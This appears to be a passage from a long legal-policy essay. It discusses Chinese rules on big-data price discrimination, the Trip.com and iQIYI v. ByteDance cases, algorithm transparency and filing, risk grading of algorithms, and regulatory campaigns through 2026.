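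In the example of the five buyers, that last step determines whether A and B have a complaint. If the seller may recover the full amount by which it undercut 8 yuan, it can recover 4.5 yuan for its sales to C, D and E. Spread over A and B, this puts the limit at 10.25 yuan, and neither has a complaint. But D and E would not have bought at 8 yuan, and the seller makes a profit on both, so it lost only the half yuan it took off C's price. If it may recover only that loss, the limit is 8.25 yuan, and both A and B have paid too much. Jiao speaks of lost profit, which suggests the second calculation, but a firm's lawyers would argue for the first.

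Jiao thinks the statute could also be used when a dominant firm offers low prices only to its rivals' customers to drive the rivals out. Chen and Zhao had only this kind of price discrimination in mind in 2021. An authority could act against it without deciding whether consumers are trading partners, because competitors suffer the harm.

### Data and consumer law

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, applies to firms of any size. A firm that uses personal data to make automated decisions must ensure that the process is transparent and the result fair, and must not impose "unreasonable" differences in price or other terms. Article 21 of the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions bars firms from using algorithms to discriminate unreasonably between consumers based on their preferences or buying habits. Neither was in force when Hu made her booking.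 A customer in her position today could rely on Article 24 without defining a market or proving dominance, but would still have to show that the firm treated customers differently.

Wen and Zhu judge whether a price difference is unreasonable by the reason for it, regardless of its size. They attribute to Wang Yuan the view that a difference is unreasonable only if it is larger than a sensible person would accept or offends the customer's dignity. They argue that Article 24 would almost never apply under a size test, because most overcharges are small. They accept differences that come from supply and demand or follow established custom, such as discounts for particular groups or introductory offers. They consider a higher price that comes from profiling the customer always unreasonable.

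This is the better reading, but the exception for introductory offers is awkward. If new customers pay 80 yuan and regular customers pay 100, the site can call the difference a discount for new customers, while regular customers can call it a surcharge. Wen and Zhu would allow such offers only for a reasonable period, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

Unlawful pricing is also hard to prove. In a 2019 food delivery case, a court in Changsha accepted the platform's answer that its fees changed over time, so orders placed at different moments were not comparable. Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law presumes that the firm was at fault, but the customer must still show that the firm broke the rules. Wen and Zhu want courts to make the platform justify a price difference once the customer proves that the platform collected personal data and that the prices differed.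 In the Changsha case, the platform would have had to explain why the fee rose at that moment.

The loss is hard to calculate, because the friend whose phone showed a lower price may also have received a personalized one. Wen and Zhu suggest fixed compensation, or making the platform explain the price difference. They also propose suing for breach of contract. In their view, a customer who clicks "agree" to general terms on data use has not agreed to let the platform use that data to overcharge them, and Chinese law resolves doubts about standard terms against the firm that wrote them.

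Later rules focus on whether customers know that they are being charged different prices. Since 2024, Article 9 of the regulation implementing the consumer protection law has barred businesses from setting different prices for the same product, on equal terms, without the consumer's knowledge. Two instruments from December 2025 apply this to platforms. SAMR issued rules on platform pricing with the National Development and Reform Commission and the Cyberspace Administration. It issued measures on platforms' own rules, announced in January 2026, with the Cyberspace Administration alone. According to Wang's summary, the two instruments bar platforms and the merchants on them from secretly using data on customers' willingness or ability to pay, preferences or habits to charge them different prices on equal terms.

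The phrase "without the consumer's knowledge" could allow openly personalized prices. Since November 2025, New York has required a notice saying "this price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A Chinese site that showed this notice beside each price could argue that it complied with the rules on secrecy. It would still be subject to Article 24, which bans unreasonable price differences whether or not the customer knows about them.

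### Jiao's caution and Wang's case for prevention

Jiao argues that antitrust authorities should intervene only where the harm clearly outweighs the benefit, and should leave most complaints to consumer law and the regulation of algorithms. One reason Jiao gives is that market pressure disciplines firms that get caught. Customers resent paying more than their friends, and companies usually blame a system error and stop. But this works only if customers find out, and Jiao's own account of disguised discounts suggests they often won't.

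Wang thinks lawyers have deferred too much to economists. Wang considers a museum's discount for pensioners fair because everyone can see who gets it and why, whereas a personalized price is secret and has nothing to do with cost. Wang describes a worldwide move since 2018 from judging cases after the event to preventing personalized pricing through consumer and data law. In Britain, for example, hiding personalized pricing from consumers now counts as a misleading omission, and the competition authority can impose fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover without going to court.

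These foreign rules support only part of Wang's position. They mostly require firms to tell customers about personalized pricing, whereas Wang says the law should generally prohibit it. Disclosure removes the secrecy, but Wang also objects to the unequal prices, which would remain.

Wang also dismisses the contrary evidence too quickly. The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found that more than 60 percent of customers could pay less under personalized pricing. Wang calls such theories largely hollow because they come from models, but Dubé and Misra's research included a trial, which Wang describes at length, at the American recruitment site ZipRecruiter. The site replaced a flat fee of 99 dollars a month with random prices between 19 and 399 dollars for new customers, then used the results to set prices. In the second month its revenue was 84 percent higher than under the flat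 fee.

ZipRecruiter then settled on price tiers rather than individual prices. Wang says this was partly because it feared competition from LinkedIn and complaints about unfairness. This supports Jiao's belief that competition and reputation restrain firms. But employers who pay every month are probably more alert than a traveller booking one night, so the restraint may be weaker in the markets where Chinese consumers complain most.

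The two scholars agree more than it first appears. Jiao focuses on what antitrust law should do, but also wants firms to disclose personalized pricing and let customers opt out. Wang still sees a role for antitrust law alongside the other laws. They differ over customers who knowingly accept personalized pricing in the hope of a bargain. Jiao would let customers make that choice, while Wang would still object to the unequal prices. In 2019 Chen called for consumer, competition, e-commerce and cybersecurity law to be used together, which both could accept. His wish to balance the interests of consumers and businesses is closer to Jiao's position.

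### The Trip.com investigation

SAMR opened its investigation of Trip.com under the Anti-Monopoly Law in January 2026, and many people expected it to deal with big-data price discrimination. Wang reports that this was part of the background, but the case was mainly about the company's control over hotels' prices, including clauses that stopped hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere. The owner of more than ten guesthouse brands said Ctrip set or changed the prices of all of them. When he travelled, he compared prices on two phones before booking.

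SAMR ended its investigation in July, finding that the company had abused its dominance over hotels. A traveller who sued now could cite that finding to help with the most expensive element of an antitrust claim. It would not settle the matter, because selling booking services to hotels and selling rooms to travellers may be separate markets.

The case may still protect travellers indirectly. Hu discovered the overcharge because the hotel's own price was lower. If a clause forces a hotel to match the platform's price, travellers can't make that comparison.

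### Could equal prices help firms collude?

HKU Business School warns that forcing firms to treat all customers alike can backfire by encouraging tacit collusion. Its article compares China's 2020 ban on big-data price discrimination by online travel sites with a 2022 British rule that stops insurers from charging renewing home or motor customers more than new ones. The two policies have much the same purpose and method, but their economic effects may be very different, according to the article. The effects depend partly on how similar the competing products are. Several travel sites typically sell the same hotel rooms, so customers have little reason other than price to prefer one site.

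An example with invented figures shows how equal prices could discourage competition between such sites. Two sites sell the same room for 500 yuan, and each pays the hotel 400. One could win 20 of its rival's customers by offering them the room at 450 yuan, which would add 1,000 yuan to its profit. If it must give its own 100 regulars the same price, it earns 5,000 yuan less from them, so it won't make the offer. The rival has the same reason to hold back, so both prices stay at 500 yuan.

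The example also complicates Jiao's point about firms that target their rivals' customers. The same discount can drive out competitors when a dominant firm offers it, and can end a high price that evenly matched firms had settled into. A strict rule of one price for everyone would prevent both. The Chinese rules are looser. Wen and Zhu read them as allowing introductory offers. Apart from Article 24 and the Provisions, the rules mainly prohibit price differences that the customer doesn't know about. A site that openly advertised 450 yuan to new customers would probably comply.

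## How open should algorithms be, and who should supervise them?

Chen discusses this question in a 2022 essay about a dispute over television clips. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, has translated the essay into English.

### iQIYI v. ByteDance

The video site iQIYI held the exclusive online rights to *Story of Yanxi Palace*, a hit drama. While the series was running, users of ByteDance's news app Toutiao uploaded clips from it. The app's program recommended the clips to other users, who played them in very large numbers. When iQIYI sued, ByteDance argued that it had only stored what users uploaded and had taken reasonable care. Beijing's Haidian District People's Court ordered ByteDance to pay 2 million yuan, 1.5 million for iQIYI's losses and 500,000 for its legal expenses.

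This was a copyright case, not a competition case, so iQIYI only had to show that ByteDance was at fault in helping its users infringe.

iQIYI's warning letters had not given the web addresses of the clips. The court still held that ByteDance should have known about them, given the drama's popularity, the way the program recommended videos, the number of plays and the feedback from users. It also found ByteDance's countermeasures inadequate. Many infringing clips appeared after the date on which the company said its copyright controls had begun, and it was slow to deal with them. Even if the program could not recognise what a clip showed, ByteDance could have narrowed the pool of videos it recommended, changed how it recommended them, or sent clips that were already spreading for a second review.

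Chen bases the platform's duty of care on control. Users agree to receive recommendations and choose what to watch, but the platform decides what to push, when and how often. He borrows the "controller principle" from data law, under which whoever controls an activity is the first to be held responsible for it. A site that only stores files has less control and therefore a lighter duty. Chen would match the duty to the platform's ability to manage information and raise it as screening technology improves.

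Article 1197 of the Civil Code makes a platform liable together with the infringing user if the platform "knows or should know" of the infringement and does not take necessary measures. Chen reads "should know" to mean that the platform did not know but had a duty to find out, which is negligence. He distinguishes this from "presumed to know", where a court infers from the facts that the platform did know. ByteDance could try to rebut such a presumption by showing that nobody in the company had noticed the clips. On Chen's reading, that would not help, and ByteDance would have to show that it had taken proper care.

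The court's evidence doesn't separate the two clearly, since high play counts and user complaints also suggest that ByteDance did know. The reasoning also doesn't transfer directly to competition law, because even if a hotel site were careless about what its pricing program does, SAMR would still have to prove an agreement or an abuse.

Chen also warns that heavier duties can give platforms more power over their users. Screening programs apply fixed criteria and cannot reliably tell infringement from lawful use. A clip that retells a whole episode may stop people from paying iQIYI to watch it, while one that shows only a few shots may be legal. A platform that fears liability has reason to suppress both. Chen therefore wants platforms to publish their review standards and have users agree to them before sharing anything. He would also apply the Civil Code's rules on standard terms to stop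 platforms from using such terms to take away users' main rights.

This warning is the best part of the essay, and it also matters for competition. A platform that must screen everything can use that duty as an excuse to demote a rival's material. Published standards would help the rival, which could check the platform's decision against them. They would help ordinary users less, since most will accept whatever terms appear when they want to post a clip.

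### What the Provisions require

Chen finds further duties of widely varying force in the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions. Article 12 only encourages companies to make their rules for searching, ranking, selecting, pushing and displaying content more transparent and easier to explain. Article 5 encourages trade associations to write standards and urge their members to follow them. Chen values this kind of self-discipline because it is more flexible than law and affects companies more directly.

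Article 24 requires algorithm filing only from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. They must file the company's name, the form of service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information they intend to publish, and update the filing when these details change. Article 23 requires the authorities to sort algorithms by type and level of risk.

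Chen expects filing and explanation to make algorithms less opaque, but he thinks laypeople who read a description of an algorithm will still struggle to understand how it works, let alone detect a risk of infringement. He also sees little reason to believe a disclosure that nobody comments on or supervises.

The early filing system gave some support to the doubt about supervision. An Jincheng, a law lecturer at China University of Political Science and Law, logged in to it while writing *算法透明层次论* (2023) and found that companies had to enter details about themselves and basic facts about the algorithm. The fields for the model and its training data were marked optional, and leaving them blank did not affect the filing.

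Companies must also audit their own algorithms under the Provisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a 2022 article that CSIS also translated, an IT professional doubts that officials can check whether companies do so. A single illegal post shows that a company's content review has failed, but the effects of a recommendation program appear only in statistics, across many users and over a long time.

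### Should regulators wait for harm?

Shen Weiwei, a legal scholar at the same university as An, is more sceptical than Chen about transparency, by which Shen means disclosing source code, input data and results in advance. In *算法透明原则的迷思* (2019), Shen argues that transparency can only play a supporting part and that the law should concentrate on holding companies accountable after the fact.

Disclosing how an algorithm works can do harm. After Google published the criteria behind PageRank, its system for ordering search results, junk websites used them to climb the rankings, so Google became secretive. Disclosure can also achieve little. The code containing the Heartbleed security flaw was open to everyone, but nobody found the flaw for two years. A program that keeps learning soon differs from the version its owner disclosed, and a company can hide the important details among thousands of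 irrelevant ones. Even when a rule is clear, people still wonder whether the company applied it to them.

Shen prefers the approach that American courts eventually took to file-sharing software, which was to ask whether a service had contributed to infringement instead of whether it ran through a central server. The Haidian court reasoned similarly, and could judge ByteDance by the clips that kept appearing, without reading any source code. This avoids both of Chen's doubts, because nobody has to understand the program in advance or trust the company's description of it.

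But somebody has to notice the harm. iQIYI could see its own drama on a competitor's app, whereas a traveller who pays 40 yuan too much for a room usually has nothing to compare the price with. Shen's preferred methods also include audits, which need records. SAMR could examine Trip.com's code and data only because they still existed when its officials arrived. Accountability after the fact therefore requires at least a prior duty to keep the evidence.

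An defends transparency more broadly, arguing that besides providing evidence and improving programs, it lets people adapt to decisions about them and puts pressure on those who run the algorithms. A borrower who doesn't know how a bank's program assesses applications cannot write a better one next time. An also cites the food delivery company Meituan, which disclosed and improved its delivery-time algorithm after media reports that it put couriers under pressure and made the roads less safe. An thinks it would have been hard to hold Meituan legally liable. But the example supports disclosure rules less than it seems to, because journalists exposed the problem before the company explained anything.

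An's proposal is to give different kinds of transparency different legal force:

- Companies should choose transparent models and publish source code where they can, or explain why they don't.
- They should follow strict procedures for filing, audits, impact assessments and individual explanations, but have some freedom over the technical content. A company could refuse to explain its model if it gave a proper reason within a fixed time, and a court could settle any dispute.
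- They should always tell people that an algorithm is making the decision. This involves no technical difficulty, so An would attach heavy penalties to it, including punitive damages where a company knowingly concealed a risk.

An also separates explanations of the whole model, which are useful to regulators, from explanations of a single result. Explaining a single result can answer Chen's doubt about laypeople. A hotel site could tell a customer that her room would have cost 460 yuan instead of 500 if she had searched from a new account. She could understand that without knowing any statistics, and she may well complain.

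She still has to trust the answer, and An's scheme is weaker on this point. An regards the optional fields in the filing system as a sensible allowance for differences between models. That seems too generous, because a company that refuses to explain its model to a user would have to give a reason, while a company that left the same information out of its filing did not. Cui Dong and Xia Yupei, in *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究* (2024), also favour limited transparency suited to the setting, but would add liability for improper disclosure. Liability would give companies a reason to tell the truth, provided someone can detect false disclosures.

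### Sorting algorithms by risk

The practical case for classified and graded governance (分类分级) is that no authority can examine every algorithm closely. Chen and Dong think it fits naturally with regular supervision (常态化监管), since both aim at security, innovation and control. They argue that China has not yet combined the two properly, and they name three obstacles: the rules adapt too slowly to new technology, the parties involved in governance don't work together well enough, and the available methods and tools don't meet practical needs.

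They ask regulators to reconsider the basic aims of algorithm governance, write more specific rules, settle who supervises whom and with what responsibilities, and develop new tools. They also want binding rules to be combined with softer methods, and companies and others to share in the work. Chen and Zhang Haodong had made a similar proposal in *常态化监管下平台互联互通的实施路向* (2023), an article on getting platforms to open up to one another, but there they wanted to grade platforms rather than algorithms. The two approaches can give different results, because a very large platform may run many harmless algorithms.

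Two hypothetical services, each with 50 million users, show how algorithms might be graded. One is a hotel site whose program resets room prices every hour, and the other is a news app whose program picks the next story. The Article 23 factors, which Chen lists, would apply to them roughly as follows.

| Factor | Hotel-pricing program | News-feed program |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on opinion or power to mobilise people | Low | High |
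| Type of content | Room prices | News and comment |
| Number of users | 50 million | 50 million |
| Importance of the data | Searches, bookings and payments | Reading habits, which may reveal political views |
| Intervention in users' behaviour | Affects what they pay | Affects what they read |

The news feed would receive a high grade and would have to be filed. The hotel program could cost its users far more money, but it might not have to be filed, because filing under Article 24 depends on the factor in the first row. Its grade would depend on how much weight an official gave to the other rows, which the list of factors doesn't specify.

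Market power is not on the list either, although the number of users is a rough substitute. A bigger problem is that the risk of collusion may come from a combination of programs, as with the learning method described earlier, which kept prices high when it faced a copy of itself. An official who graded the hotel program alone would miss this risk. The grade would have to change when a rival bought the same software, even if the code stayed the same.

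For the news feed, it is harder to decide what a high grade should require. Chen's warning about power over users applies if the app must check every story before recommending it, and his doubt about unsupervised disclosure applies if it must only file a report. It is also unclear who should be in charge. The Cyberspace Administration is the obvious supervisor for news and SAMR for hotel prices, but a feed that buries a competitor's videos concerns both. Chen and Dong are right that responsibilities need to be settled, which a grade alone won't do.

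### The campaigns since 2024

In November 2024 the four agencies behind the Provisions began a campaign against common problems with platform algorithms. According to Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, its targets included repetitive recommendations that trap users in "information cocoons", manipulated rankings, harm to delivery workers and big-data price discrimination. Li (2024) reported in *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms* that the authorities also wanted companies to promote "healthy content". Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* also lists stronger data security and better services for minors and the elderly among the campaign's aims.

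Companies had until 31 December to examine and correct themselves. Officials were to verify the results in January and finish an in-depth assessment by 14 February 2025, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*. This partly met Chen's concern about unsupervised disclosure, because officials were supposed to check what companies reported. They also had a detailed checklist. Cai notes that, for information cocoons, it covered users' choice of interests, the labels that platforms attach to users, measures against addiction, and rights over personal data. But about six weeks is little time to check the largest platforms on so many subjects, and regular supervision is meant to replace short bursts of inspections like this one.

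Official language has since moved closer to Chen's. *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), a review in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, notes that the current five-year plan calls for better long-term mechanisms for governing online content and conduct. The review also quotes Xi Jinping calling in 2018 for the party, government, companies, society and internet users to share governance, so Chen's support for shared governance follows an existing official line. CCTV News (2026) reported that in September 2026 SAMR promised to supervise platforms' data, algorithms, rules and traffic more closely, and said it would guide companies towards greater transparency.

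Even so, the Cyberspace Administration announced another campaign on 20 July 2026 to protect minors, aimed partly at recommendation programs that push doctored cartoons with sexual or violent content. Luo Jianglong welcomes it in the newspaper commentary *别让算法成为算计孩子的无形凶器* (2026) because earlier efforts mostly deleted posts and closed accounts while the programs kept recommending similar material.

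The tools platforms have offered their users are less impressive. Several apps now let people check how narrow their feed is or widen it with a tap. Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie, researchers at the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, complain in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”* (2026) that companies bury these tools deep in the settings and hardly mention them, so few people use them. Those who do soon find the feed narrowing again unless they respond eagerly to the new material. In 2022 the IT worker who wrote the article on off-switches already needed some time to find them in several major apps, even when looking for them.

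Wang and Zhang want research institutes, consumer associations or news organisations to test regularly whether users know about the tools and can find and use them, and to publish a ranking. This would answer Chen's doubts fairly well, because the testers would not need source code, the public could understand the results, and companies would not be assessing themselves. The tests would not show why a program recommends what it does, but users who want a more varied feed may not care about that.

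Work on delivery algorithms has been more sustained. Zhao Shitang of the Communist Party's Central Social Work Department told reporters in September that officials dealt with eight major platforms in 2025 and extended the effort to 25 companies in 2026, including local ones. Zhao said that unreasonable order assignments and unclear pay rules had improved, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026), though this is the department's own assessment of its work. In some places the app now stops the delivery clock while a courier waits at a red light, a change that couriers can easily check for themselves.
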